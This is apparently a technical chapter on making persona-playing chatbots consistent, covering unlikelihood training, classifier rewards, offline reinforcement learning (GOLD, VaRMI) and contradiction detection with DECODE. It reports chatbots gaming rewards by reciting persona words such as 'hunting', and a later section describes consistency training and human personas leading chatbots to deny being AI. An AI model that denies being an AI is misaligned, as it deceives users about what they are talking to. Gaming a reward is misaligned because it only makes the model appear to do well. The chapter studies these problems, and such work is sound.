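BoB's second decoder has access to the whole draft, so its perplexities may not be comparable with those of the other models. The most informative comparison is therefore between the two versions of BoB. Unlikelihood training increased the perplexity gap between entailing and contradicting replies almost tenfold. BoB was not trained on Dialogue NLI's labels, so it can't have learned this from that dataset's rules. It evidently learned something about contradiction from MultiNLI that also applies to statements about jobs and pets.

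The human scores changed much less, from 0.48 to 0.60. With 100 replies per model, the standard error of that difference is probably around 0.1, so chance could explain much of it. An average also can't show whether BoB contradicted its persona less often or just talked about it more. Nie and colleagues were right to be wary of perplexity, since the perplexity a model assigns to contradictions can change hugely while people notice only a small difference.

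These results are evidence against the worry that unlikelihood training makes replies incoherent. On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters scored fluency at 4.12 with the training and 3.81 without it, and relevance at 4.09 with it and 3.80 without it. Song and colleagues credit much of the improvement in fluency to the additional text in the inference data, so the unlikelihood penalty itself may not have improved the replies, but it doesn't seem to have made them worse.

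Learning consistency separately also reduced the need for conversations with personas, which are expensive to collect. The perplexity gap was 73.8 with half of the Persona-Chat training data and 74.0 with a quarter. The human consistency score was 0.62 with an eighth of the data, about the same as with all of it.

Song and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, using 5 million conversations from the social network Weibo and a Chinese translation of MultiNLI. Annotators found that only 1% of the replies in a random sample were about the speaker's own profile. On those conversations, unlikelihood training made little difference to human consistency scores (0.01 with it, −0.06 without). On a test set chosen to include more personal replies, the scores were 0.15 with it and 0.09 without.

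## Using the classifier as a reward

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of contradictions that someone else has written. Before developing BoB, Song and colleagues tried training a chatbot on its own replies instead. A classifier trained on Dialogue NLI scored each reply by comparing it with each persona sentence, and training then made high-scoring replies more likely. This is reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward.

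### Policy gradient

Ordinary training uses calculus to change each of the model's internal numbers slightly, in the direction that reduces the loss. A classifier's score can't be used this way directly, because the classifier takes finished words as input. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *SeqGAN* that a "slight change" to a word makes little sense, since the vocabulary probably has no word that corresponds to it.

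Policy gradient methods change the probability of the reply instead of the reply itself. Suppose the chatbot sees a persona and conversation $x$, writes the reply $y$ and receives the reward $R$. Training then changes the model's internal numbers, $\theta$, by an amount proportional to

$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second factor is the direction of change that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a positive score makes the model more likely to repeat what it did, and a negative score makes it less likely to. When $R = 1$, the step is the same as in imitation training, except that the model imitates its own reply.

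When the reward is negative, the step pushes the reply's log-probability down with no lower limit, a problem the unlikelihood loss avoids. This problem matters less here because the model trains on replies it generates itself. Once a bad reply becomes unlikely, the model seldom generates it, so training seldom reduces its probability further.

### The two rewards

For each persona sentence, the classifier gives a confidence that the reply entails it and a confidence that the reply contradicts it. Song and colleagues took the highest of each. If $E_i$ and $C_i$ are the two confidences for persona sentence $i$, the consistency reward is

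$$R_{\text{con}} = \max_i E_i - \max_i C_i$$

The reward ranges from −1 to 1, and a reply unrelated to the persona gets about 0. The reward therefore distinguishes entailing replies from neutral ones, which the unlikelihood training that Shea and Yu criticised does not do.

The naturalness reward, $R_{\text{nat}}$, comes from a second classifier, which estimates the probability that a person wrote the reply. The idea comes from *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017), which compares this classifier to the human judge in a Turing test. Song and colleagues trained it on human replies and the chatbot's own, and kept retraining it as the chatbot changed. They left the consistency classifier fixed because nobody was labelling the new replies for consistency.

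The total reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = 0.4\,R_{\text{nat}} + 0.6\,R_{\text{con}}$$

Suppose the chatbot is playing the nurse, and the bus driver asks about music. The chatbot answers "mostly country, especially johnny cash." With invented confidences, the classifier is 0.90 sure that this entails "i love country music", and its highest confidence in a contradiction with any of the five persona sentences is 0.02. The consistency reward is 0.88. If the naturalness reward is 0.70, the total is $0.4 \times 0.70 + 0.6 \times 0.88 = 0.81$. Here is how some other replies might do:

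| Reply | Highest entailment | Highest contradiction | Naturalness | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mostly country, especially johnny cash. | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| country country country country. | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| anything i can sing along to. | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| country! i play it on planes, i love flying. | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| i hate country music. | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.28 |

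The reply about planes contradicts "i hate flying", but it gets the same reward as the harmless remark about singing along because the credit for entailment cancels the penalty for contradiction. Welleck and colleagues' filter would have penalised the reply, since their formula gives no credit for entailment.

"Country country country country" scores higher than the harmless remark because, under these weights, a reply can lose at most 0.4 for being unnatural but can gain 0.6 for entailing the persona.

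Neither reward depends on what the other speaker said. Song and colleagues tried adding the other speaker's message to the naturalness classifier's input, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy, so they left the message out. A chatbot could therefore get a high reward for answering a question about food with "i am a nurse", and it had to learn relevance by imitating human replies.

### Scoring unfinished replies

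Giving every word in a reply the same reward penalises harmless words, as the unlikelihood loss does. In an example from Li, Monroe and colleagues, a chatbot answers "what's your name" with "I don't know", and "I" gets the same low reward as "don't" and "know".

Song and colleagues gave each word its own reward, using a technique from SeqGAN. The classifiers can only score finished replies, so the chatbot completes the unfinished reply several times by sampling, and the average reward of the completions becomes the reward for the latest word:

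$$Q(y_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R\left(\text{completion}_n \text{ of } y_{1:t}\right)$$

Here $y_{1:t}$ is the reply up to word $t$, and Song and colleagues used $N = 5$. Suppose the nurse chatbot has written "i hate". Of its five completions, two are "i hate flying", which fits the persona and scores 0.81 each time. Two are "i hate country music", which score −0.28 each, and one is "i hate mondays", which scores 0.31. The average is 0.27, so "hate" gets a mildly positive reward. If the chatbot continues with "country", all five completions will probably contradict the persona, and the average drops to about −0.28. Most of the penalty now applies to "country", the word that caused the contradiction.

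This makes training take a lot of computation. A 20-word reply needs 100 completions, and Li, Monroe and colleagues had to spread the work over eight graphics processors. Five completions may also be nearly identical, which gives a poor estimate. Song and colleagues therefore started the completions with the five most probable next words, a different one for each, and sampled only the words after that.

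Training on rewards alone was also unstable. When Li, Monroe and colleagues tried it, the chatbot's perplexity shot up after a few hours. They explain that once a chatbot's replies become bad, it learns from the rewards that they are bad, but has almost no chance of randomly sampling a good one. To address this, they alternated reward training with training to imitate human replies, and Song and colleagues did the same.

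### Fewer contradictions, more about the persona

Song and colleagues tested the method on Persona-Chat with a fairly small recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time. A third classifier, DIIN, labelled each chatbot's replies. These are the percentages of replies that DIIN labelled as entailing or contradicting the persona:

| Source of replies | Entailing | Contradicting |
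| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 48.00 | 1.16 |
| DeepCopy | 14.62 | 12.17 |
| Transformer | 14.20 | 9.00 |
| Reward from a simple classifier | 18.71 | 5.93 |
| Reward from BERT | 19.07 | 5.56 |

Of the six chatbots trained without the new reward, the Transformer had the fewest contradictions, and DeepCopy, which can copy words from the persona, had the most entailments. The new method produced 38% fewer contradictions than the Transformer and 30% more entailments than DeepCopy.

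People's replies entailed something in the persona 48% of the time, still about two and a half times as often as the best chatbot's.

The reward classifier's accuracy had surprisingly little effect on the chatbots' contradiction rates. BERT labelled 89.1% of the Dialogue NLI test pairs correctly and the simple classifier 81.3%, but the contradiction rates of the chatbots trained with them differed by only 0.37 percentage points. Song and colleagues conclude that the method works regardless of the classifier's design. The difference may be small because random mistakes average out over many replies. Mistakes that both classifiers learned from the same labels would not average out, and this comparison can't reveal them.

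### What happens without the naturalness reward

Song and colleagues also trained versions of their chatbot with only some of the rewards. The variety of the replies is the number of different two-word sequences in them, relative to the amount of text.

| Training | Perplexity | Variety | Entailing | Contradicting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 34.5 | 8.2% | 13.23% | 12.08% |
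| With naturalness reward | 32.3 | 10.8% | 14.01% | 11.32% |
| With consistency reward (BERT) | 41.3 | 5.2% | 17.13% | 7.19% |
| With both | 29.9 | 12.8% | 19.07% | 5.56% |

The consistency reward produced most of the reduction in contradictions, but on its own it made the chatbot's language worse, raising perplexity from 34.5 to 41.3 and reducing variety by more than a third. Adding the naturalness reward made both measures better than under imitation alone.

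More surprisingly, the naturalness reward also improved consistency. It might have been expected to cost some, since it takes 40% of the weight. Perhaps repetitive or garbled replies are less likely to express a persona sentence clearly enough for DIIN to recognise it. (Shea and Yu left this reward out of their version, which used a classifier trained on MultiNLI and brought BlenderBot 3 no significant gain. Their reason was that leaving it out improves consistency, but this table points the other way.)

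Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020) give examples of such damage in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*. They also used a classifier trained on Dialogue NLI as a reward, but averaged its confidences over all the persona sentences and counted contradiction twice as heavily as entailment. When this was the only reward, a chatbot whose persona was "i like hunting" answered "hi how are you doing?" with "hunting" repeated five times, and gave the same answer when asked about hobbies. Another chatbot, playing an aircraft mechanic, kept saying that it fixed airplanes.

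On the validation data, 34% of the pairs of a reply and a persona sentence were entailments under this reward, compared with 14% under a balanced one. The additional entailments increased the chatbot's reward, but its contradiction rate was no lower, at 1.36% compared with 1.32% under the balanced reward.

The balanced reward gave consistency a weight of 0.4 and divided the rest among similarity to the previous message, fluency and not repeating words. The similarity term takes into account the previous message, which Song and colleagues' reward ignores.

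Mesgar and colleagues also tried rewarding only fluency. This produced the lowest contradiction rate, 0.20%, because 99% of the pairs were neutral. A low contradiction rate is therefore weak evidence of a good chatbot unless the chatbot still talks about its persona.

### Checking the scores

Song and colleagues graded the chatbot with a different classifier, DIIN, because they recognised that it would be unfair to use the BERT classifier that had trained it. This rules out the possibility that the chatbot had merely learned BERT's quirks. But DIIN applies the same kind of entailment and contradiction labels, and its accuracy on Dialogue NLI was 88.8%, almost the same as BERT's. If both classifiers learned the same mistakes from those labels, the grades are circular in the same way as the tests of the re-ranking filter, though less directly.

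The way they combined DIIN's labels could also leave some contradictions uncounted. They counted a reply as entailing if it entailed any persona sentence, even if it contradicted another. The nurse's reply about loving flying would count as an entailment, not a contradiction. The 5.56% therefore covers only replies that contradict the persona without entailing any of it. Since the reward increased entailments, part of the fall in contradictions could come from replies that now both entailed and contradicted persona sentences. Song and colleagues don't report how many replies did both.

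Human judges could have settled these questions, but they labelled most of the sampled replies neutral, and the difference between chatbots was not statistically significant. The lack of significance isn't surprising at such low rates, because a study would need about 900 replies from each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 9% and 5.56%.

Five judges checked DIIN's labels by scoring 150 pairs in each of its three categories from 0 (definite contradiction) to 4 (definite entailment). More than half of the pairs DIIN labelled entailment averaged at least 2.5, and most neutral pairs averaged 2. Song and colleagues call this relatively good agreement, but people might not clearly support a large minority of the entailment labels. The scores also don't measure which chatbot was more consistent.

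They cite Dziri and colleagues for the general idea of replacing human judges with a classifier, but that evidence is modest. Dziri and colleagues' best classifier matched the majority human label for 55% of replies to Reddit conversations and 50% of replies to film dialogue. People even rated the replies it called neutral lower than those it called contradictions, since the neutral ones were often off topic.

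Judges rated Song and colleagues' chatbot slightly better overall than the Transformer. They scored 100 replies from each chatbot from 0 to 2, and the averages were 1.20 and 1.12. Zeros made up 18.0% of the ratings for Song and colleagues' chatbot and 21.2% for the Transformer, but a zero could mean a contradiction, an irrelevant reply or broken grammar.

Mesgar and colleagues provide more direct human evidence. Seven judges labelled 100 replies from their chatbot before reinforcement learning and 100 after it:

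| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent, according to people | 43.7% | 52.7% |
| Contradicting, according to people | 17.7% | 14.0% |
| Entailing pairs, according to the classifier | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Contradicting pairs, according to the classifier | 1.8% | 1.75% |

The increase in consistent replies is fairly convincing, but the fall in contradictions is less so, because it amounts to 26 of 700 judgements and the seven judgements of each reply are not independent. The new chatbot also gave a contradictory reply in about 15% of the cases where the original had given a consistent one.

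The classifier apparently missed many of the contradictions that people noticed. It flagged 1.8% of the pairs of a reply and a persona sentence. Each persona has four or five sentences, so those pairs could involve at most about 9% of replies, and people found contradictions in nearly twice as many. Part of the difference comes from the instructions, which told judges to also count conflicts with the earlier conversation. But a reward can't discourage contradictions that the classifier doesn't detect. In one of Mesgar and colleagues' examples, the persona included "my wife left me and took my children" and "i do not believe in god", and the trained chatbot said it liked going to church to sing with its wife.

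### Rewards from entailment models and language models

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to summarisation in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They rewarded a model when the source article entailed its summary. They report a similar trade-off, in which better consistency may make summaries less informative or closer to copies of the article.

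More recent work replaces the NLI classifier with a large language model. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to play a conversation partner, a student and a therapy patient. A 70-billion-parameter model compared each line with the character description and returned 1 if it was consistent and 0 if it wasn't. The training used PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much a single update can change the model. Consistency scores rose by 58.5% for the conversation partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient.

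This judge takes the whole description as input, so it can in principle detect conflicts that a comparison of two sentences would miss. In casual conversation it agreed with human raters on 75% of lines, while the raters agreed with each other on 71%. However, a language model acting as judge supplied both the reward and the main evaluation, so the test is more circular than Song and colleagues'. People rated only ten conversations with the trained models, though Abdulhai and colleagues say these ratings supported the finding of improvement.

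Their reward also gives a neutral line the same score as one that expresses the persona. That removes the incentive to keep mentioning hunting, but a model could get the top score by saying nothing specific. Abdulhai and colleagues also caution that people sometimes change for good reasons. Their work started from the problem that simulated patients with depression seemed cured after a few turns. A reward for matching the original description discourages such sudden recoveries, but it may also penalise a patient who gradually responds to therapy.

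## Offline reinforcement learning from the labels

Online reinforcement learning, which Song and colleagues used, takes a lot of computation because the chatbot has to keep writing new replies during training and classifiers have to score them. Shea and Yu avoided both steps by using offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed collection of examples. They attached rewards to replies that people had already written in Persona-Chat. Based on the labels in Dialogue NLI, a reply gets +1 if it entails a persona sentence and −1 if it contradicts one.

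The fixed replies also remove the need for a naturalness reward. People wrote all of them, so the chatbot can't earn a high reward by repeating "hunting" five times.

### Attaching rewards to real conversations

When Li and colleagues put Dialogue NLI pairs back into conversations, they kept the persona and swapped in a new reply, which often didn't answer the previous message. Shea and Yu kept the reply and changed the persona:

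1. They took a pair made up of an utterance from the Persona-Chat training set and a persona sentence.
2. They found the point in a conversation where someone had said that utterance. The conversation up to that point became the context, and the utterance became the reply.
3. They added the pair's persona sentence to the speaker's persona.
4. They removed the speaker's original persona sentences that might conflict with the new one, which they identified by comparing triples.
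5. They dropped neutral pairs, which would have had a reward of 0, and used an NLI classifier to filter out further examples whose triples missed something relevant.

About 42,000 replies remained.

In the invented conversation, the nurse says "walking my dogs, then a johnny cash tribute show. do you like music?" Suppose Dialogue NLI labels this utterance and "i do not have a dog" a contradiction. That sentence then replaces "i have two dogs" in the nurse's persona, and the reply, which was good under the original persona, now has a reward of −1. If another pair matches the same utterance with "i own a dog", the reply also appears with a reward of +1. The chatbot then has to use the persona, because the reply alone doesn't determine whether it is good.

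The procedure has a weakness because step 4 checks the persona but not the speaker's earlier turns. If the nurse had already mentioned the dogs, the conversation would conflict with the new persona. Training would then penalize a reply for being consistent with what the nurse said earlier.

A program written by Welleck and colleagues computed the labels from the human triples, so the rewards aren't really "human-annotated", the term Shea and Yu use. Every reply here is an utterance, so every reward also depends on the error-prone step that matched triples to utterances. The classifier in step 5 probably removed some bad examples, but it kept the reply about growing up in a small town, whose reward of −1 is doubtful.

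Abdulhai and colleagues criticise earlier offline work for relying on a small set of human-labelled examples, which limits how far it can scale. Shea and Yu themselves call the fixed number of examples their biggest limitation. The labels were free because the dataset already existed, but getting more would mean collecting new conversations or having a language model write them.

### Importance weights

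Policy gradient training assumes that the chatbot wrote the replies it learns from. In a fixed dataset, some replies will be much more common or much rarer than they would be if the chatbot were talking. The standard correction multiplies each example's update by an importance weight:

$$w = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_b(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the chatbot's probability of writing the reply, and $p_b$ is the data source's probability of producing it. If the chatbot would write a reply 2% of the time and people would write it 1% of the time, the reply's weight is 2, because it appears in the data half as often as the chatbot would write it.

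These weights can vary widely because the ratio for a whole reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the chatbot is twice as likely as people to produce each token in a ten-token reply, the reply's weight is 1,024. A few such replies would dominate the training. Researchers therefore often weight each token by its own ratio alone, which makes the correction less accurate but more stable.

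The other difficulty is that nobody knows $p_b$. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, proposed a method called GOLD that treats every training example as equally likely. The denominator is then the same for all of them and can be left out, so each token's weight is just the model's own probability for it:

$$w_t = p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Pang and He used GOLD to train models on good examples of summaries, translations and questions. Because GOLD favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, it makes the model better at a narrower range of outputs. In one question-writing test, a score for overlap with human questions rose from 14.2 to 16.1, but the model's perplexity on the human questions rose from 29 to 158.

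Shea and Yu also tried a variant of their own, VaRMI (Variance-Reducing MLE-Initialized importance sampling). Their chatbot had already learned to imitate good Persona-Chat replies, so they assumed that its probabilities for such replies were close to people's and set those weights to one:

$$w_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the reward is } +1 \\ p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) & \text{if the reward is } -1 \end{cases}$$

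When the weight and reward are both one, the training step for a good reply is the same as in ordinary imitation learning. VaRMI also makes the weights less variable. Their standard deviation was 1.91 times their average with VaRMI and 3.81 times with GOLD.

### The two methods on one pair of replies

Suppose that, for the earlier speaker who mentioned walking the dogs, "i have two dogs" has a reward of +1 and "i have no dogs" a reward of −1. The probabilities are the same invented ones as before. The push that training applies to the token's own score, up or down, is the reward times the weight times $(1-p)$.

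| Reply | Token | Probability | GOLD weight | GOLD push | VaRMI weight | VaRMI push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | i | 1/2 | 0.50 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.50 |
| | have | 1/4 | 0.25 | +0.19 | 1 | +0.75 |
| | two | 1/8 | 0.13 | +0.11 | 1 | +0.88 |
| | dogs | 1/4 | 0.25 | +0.19 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Bad | i | 1/2 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| | have | 1/4 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
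| | no | 1/16 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| | dogs | 1/2 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

In the good reply, "two" gets the smallest update under GOLD and the largest under VaRMI. GOLD does little to raise the probability of a good word when the model gives that word a low probability.

The methods also treat shared words differently. Both replies start with "i have", and under GOLD the pushes on those two words cancel exactly. Under VaRMI the good reply wins, with a net push of +0.25 on "i" and +0.56 on "have". This holds in general for a word that is equally common in good and bad replies to the same conversation. Its net push under VaRMI is

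$$(1-p) - p(1-p) = (1-p)^2$$

which stays positive until the probability reaches one. Under unlikelihood training with $\alpha = 1$, the same word would end up with a probability of only one half.

Shea and Yu's objection that unlikelihood training punishes individual words therefore applies partly to their own method, which gives every word in a bad reply the same reward of −1. The word "no" again gets the smallest push. Unlikelihood training pushes a token's score down by $p$, while both offline methods push it down by $p(1-p)$. These pushes are nearly equal for a token with a probability of 1/16, but at a probability of 0.9 the offline push is a tenth as strong. Words the model is almost sure of are often harmless, so the weaker push should do less damage to the chatbot's grammar.

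*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same rule to train large language models on mathematics problems. Correct solutions get a weight of one. A wrong solution's weight is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, capped at one. This weight shrinks as the current model becomes less likely to produce that solution.

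Without the weights, an 8-billion-parameter model improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions contained no usable answer. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but gave lower accuracy. Shea and Yu had left open whether VaRMI would work on other tasks, and these results suggest its basic idea does.

Le Roux and colleagues also prove that the weights on bad examples must be allowed to fall to zero. With any positive minimum, the training objective has no upper limit, and they argue that the model must eventually degenerate. Shea and Yu set a small minimum, following Pang and He, because training was slow without one. They trained for only four passes through the data, which may be why the minimum caused no obvious trouble.

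### Results on BlenderBot 3

Shea and Yu started from the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot released by Meta. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with 175 billion parameters, internet access and a long-term memory. Shea and Yu switched off search and memory in their version because both made frequent errors. Training took about 36 hours per method on two graphics processors.

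They tested the chatbots on the 542 cases that Kim and colleagues had used, in which a chatbot ranks 31 candidate replies. In this table the four columns don't overlap, so each row adds up to about 100%:

| Chatbot | Real utterance | Entailing | Random | Contradicting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlenderBot 3 | 26.6 | 29.5 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| With online rewards | 27.5 | 30.4 | 10.9 | 31.2 |
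| With GOLD | 37.5 | 37.3 | 5.4 | 19.9 |
| With VaRMI | 37.6 | 37.6 | 4.4 | 20.3 |

BlenderBot 3 had already been trained on Persona-Chat, yet it ranked a contradiction first almost as often as the 32.3% expected from random choice. Both offline methods reduced BlenderBot 3's rate by about a third, and their results differed by two cases.

In Kim and colleagues' tests with other chatbots, the NLI filter did better on contradictions than offline training, but it made the chatbots choose random replies more often. Offline training cut the share of random replies by more than half, probably because it rewards replies that express the persona.

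The online method made no significant difference, but its classifier was trained on MultiNLI rather than Dialogue NLI. The offline methods were trained on labels from the same collection of triples as the test, which could explain some of their advantage.

Shea and Yu also tracked the loss on about 5,000 held-out conversations. As intended, VaRMI nearly doubled the loss on contradicting replies and slightly lowered it on entailing ones. GOLD raised both losses, but raised the one on contradicting replies more. The example above suggests why: GOLD's updates to shared words can cancel out, and it only weakly reinforces unexpected good words. Pang and He had seen a similar rise in the perplexity of good examples.

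### The human study

Ninety people, mostly college students, each chatted with one of three chatbots for at least seven turns, with 30 people per chatbot. Afterwards they saw the chatbot's persona and rated from 1 to 5 how good the conversation was and how well the chatbot had represented the persona.

| Chatbot | Quality, raw | Quality, calibrated | Consistency, raw | Consistency, calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
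| BlenderBot 3 | 3.20 ± 1.03 | 3.18 ± 0.26 | 3.67 ± 1.32 | 3.66 ± 0.27 |
| With GOLD | 2.77 ± 1.17 | 2.72 ± 0.28 | 4.30 ± 0.84 | 4.23 ± 0.24 |
| With VaRMI | 3.33 ± 0.99 | 3.35 ± 0.28 | 3.97 ± 1.01 | 3.99 ± 0.25 |

GOLD scored highest on consistency and lowest on quality, while VaRMI scored above the original chatbot on both. Shea and Yu conclude that VaRMI improves both, but the evidence is weak. In the raw scores, GOLD's gain in consistency is the only statistically significant improvement. VaRMI's gain in quality, 0.13 points, is about half its standard error.

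Shea and Yu report significant gains for VaRMI after calibration, but their test apparently treats the calibrated ± figures as the spread of 30 individual ratings. Those figures more likely describe the uncertainty of the average, as in the study by Welleck and colleagues. If so, VaRMI's calibrated gain in quality is 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.38, which could easily be chance. Each person also rated only one conversation, which makes it hard for calibration to distinguish a harsh judge from a bad chat.

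The consistency question was how well the chatbot represented its persona, so a chatbot that recites its persona would score highly. Nobody counted contradictions in these conversations, so GOLD's score of 4.30 could reflect fewer contradictions, more mentions of the persona, or both.

### Talking about the persona too much

The comments people left suggest that much of GOLD's score came from the chatbot mentioning its persona. Several complained that it ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona, and some said the conversation felt scripted. One GOLD chatbot, playing a nurse who was a devout Catholic and loved pizza, answered "Every time i eat pizza." when asked how often it went to confession.

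VaRMI reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A VaRMI chatbot whose favourite food was ice cream kept bringing up ice cream after the user asked it to stop. When the user wanted advice on what colour to wear to a party, the chatbot asked what colour the ice cream was.

Only the original BlenderBot 3 drew several complaints about using too little of its persona. It said it was a professional musician but not very good at any instrument, because its parents were police officers and it had never learned.

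This behaviour follows from the rewards. Shea and Yu had criticised unlikelihood training for treating entailing and neutral replies alike, and they dropped the neutral ones. Every reply that their training encouraged therefore expressed a persona sentence, and no example showed the chatbot that it could just answer the question. Only about half of people's replies in Song and colleagues' test expressed the persona. GOLD may have strengthened the tendency by concentrating on output to which the chatbot already gave a high probability, although the two methods also used different learning rates.

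Shea and Yu acknowledge that more persona isn't always better, especially in a seven-turn conversation, and suggest that the best consistency score may be closer to VaRMI's than to GOLD's. A reward based only on the persona and the reply can't be used to find the best score, because that score depends on what the other speaker said.

Large language models have the same habit without this training. Shin, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, gave Persona-Chat personas to four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1. They separated messages related to something in the persona from messages about other subjects, and measured "overuse", meaning irrelevant or excessive use of the persona. They also computed the C score with a classifier trained on Dialogue NLI. These are the averages for messages that had nothing to do with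 the persona:

| What the model received | Overuse (lower is better) | C score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No persona | 0.598 | 0.112 |
| One irrelevant persona sentence | 0.822 | 0.517 |
| The whole persona | 0.898 | 0.919 |

C scores were highest where models overused the persona most. With the whole persona, the score was higher for unrelated messages (0.919), where a model should leave its persona out, than for related ones (0.868). The overuse measure is also imperfect, since it gives 0.598 to models that had no persona to overuse. But the C score clearly rewards a chatbot for bringing up its persona whether or not it is relevant to the message.

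Shin and colleagues reduced overuse without retraining the models. They compared a model's internal activity when it read the whole persona with when it read only the relevant sentences, then subtracted the average difference from its activity as it replied. Llama 3.1's overuse score on Persona-Chat fell from 0.917 to 0.743.

### A reward for denying being a bot

Shea and Yu warn that giving a chatbot a human persona encourages it to pretend to be human. If a user asks whether it is a bot, the honest answer will almost certainly contradict the persona, so training for consistency favours a denial. They told everyone in their study that the conversation was with a bot, and recommend that others do the same.

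The warning follows from Dialogue NLI's broad definition of contradiction, which covers pairs of sentences that the same character is unlikely to say, such as "i am a nurse" and "i am a chatbot". Also, all the replies with a reward of +1 came from people playing human characters.

Shea and Yu didn't measure how often their chatbots denied being bots, but later studies found that a persona can make a chatbot less likely to say it is one, even without a consistency reward. In *Disclosure By Design* (2026), Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues asked six text models questions such as "Are you a human?" When their instructions described them as a helpful assistant, most models said they were AI almost every time. With a simple human persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most did so less than half the time. When the instructions also told them not to admit to being AI, all six admitted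 it less than 1.5% of the time.

Gausen and colleagues propose separating a chatbot's role from its identity. A chatbot could stay in character when asked whether it is a maths tutor, but would have to answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. Shea and Yu's method would then need to give honest answers to the second question a positive reward, even when they contradict the persona.

Adding a sentence to the instructions can also make models more likely to disclose that they are AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 models playing a neurosurgeon about the source and limits of their expertise. They acknowledged being AI in 22.7% of their answers. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised this to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%.

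## Whether the labels carry over to real conversations

Most of the tests described so far used sentences from Persona-Chat, and many relied on the same triples as the training labels. Deployed chatbots talk about many other things, and their contradictions don't follow a list of opposed facts. The main evidence on how well a classifier trained on Dialogue NLI handles such conversations comes from DECODE, a dataset of deliberate contradictions that Nie and colleagues published in 2020.

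### Contradictions written on purpose

Crowdworkers received part of an existing conversation and added one or two turns, so that the last turn contradicted something the same speaker had said before. They also marked the earlier turns involved in the contradiction. The conversations came from ConvAI2, Wizard of Wikipedia, EmpatheticDialogues and Blended Skill Talk. No worker could write more than 20 examples, which kept any one person's habits from dominating the data. The workers produced 17,713 contradicting dialogues, and Nie and colleagues added the same number of dialogues without contradictions from the same collections.

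In one example, a speaker hopes the other person will stay in touch with some old friends, and soon afterwards advises forgetting them. In another, a speaker agrees that a cigarette stain must be embarrassing and later calls it no big deal. None of the 59 relations in Dialogue NLI could represent either conflict.

Other workers then checked about 6,300 of the contradictions, and at least two of three agreed with the writer in 84% of cases. The figure was 71% for the contradictions that rules produced in Dialogue NLI, so writing contradictions by hand is evidently more reliable.

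Nie and colleagues also collected contradictions from real bots. They had workers chat with a range of chatbots, including some trained with the unlikelihood loss, and mark any turn in which the bot contradicted itself. They told some workers to try to provoke contradictions. From these chats they made a test set of 764 conversations, half of which end in a contradiction, and three more people checked each label.

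### Whole conversations or single pairs

Nie and colleagues compared two kinds of detector, both based on RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook. Each estimates the probability that the last turn, $u_n$, is a contradiction, and treats entailment and neutral as one label, "non-contradiction".

The whole-conversation detector reads all the earlier turns as one long text:

$$\hat{y} = f([u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{n-1}],\, u_n)$$

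The pairwise detector takes the highest probability from its comparisons with the same speaker's earlier turns, $S$:

$$\hat{y} = \max_{u_i \in S} f(u_i, u_n)$$

Both detectors flag a contradiction when $\hat{y}$ is above 0.5.

Suppose the nurse says "i'm an only child" after three earlier turns. With invented numbers, the pairwise detector might give a contradiction probability of 0.02 for the turn about the night shift, 0.05 for the one about Johnny Cash and 0.94 for "my sister lives next door". The result is the highest of the three, 0.94, which also shows which sentence the nurse contradicted.

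When trained on DECODE, the whole-conversation detector labeled 96.9% of DECODE's own test set correctly, compared with 93.2% for the pairwise detector. But on the bot conversations, it labeled 70.0% correctly, compared with 84.7% for the pairwise detector.

A further test suggests why. Nie and colleagues took contradicting dialogues and deleted the turns that the last turn contradicted, so the correct label became "non-contradiction". The pairwise detector got 78% of these right, and the whole-conversation detector only 34%. The whole-conversation detector had apparently learned to recognise the kind of last turn that workers write when asked for a contradiction. The non-contradicting last turns came from existing conversations, so they probably differed from the workers' turns in style as well as meaning.

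### How well Dialogue NLI transfers

These are the results for the pairwise detector with different training data. Random guessing would score 50% in the first two columns. The last column is also for the DECODE test set, but it counts an answer as correct only if the detector also identified exactly the right earlier turns.

| Training data | DECODE | Bot conversations | DECODE, with the right evidence |
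| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue NLI | 76.5% | 75.3% | 63.1% |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 77.4% | 73.2% | 47.7% |
| DECODE | 93.2% | 84.7% | 80.9% |

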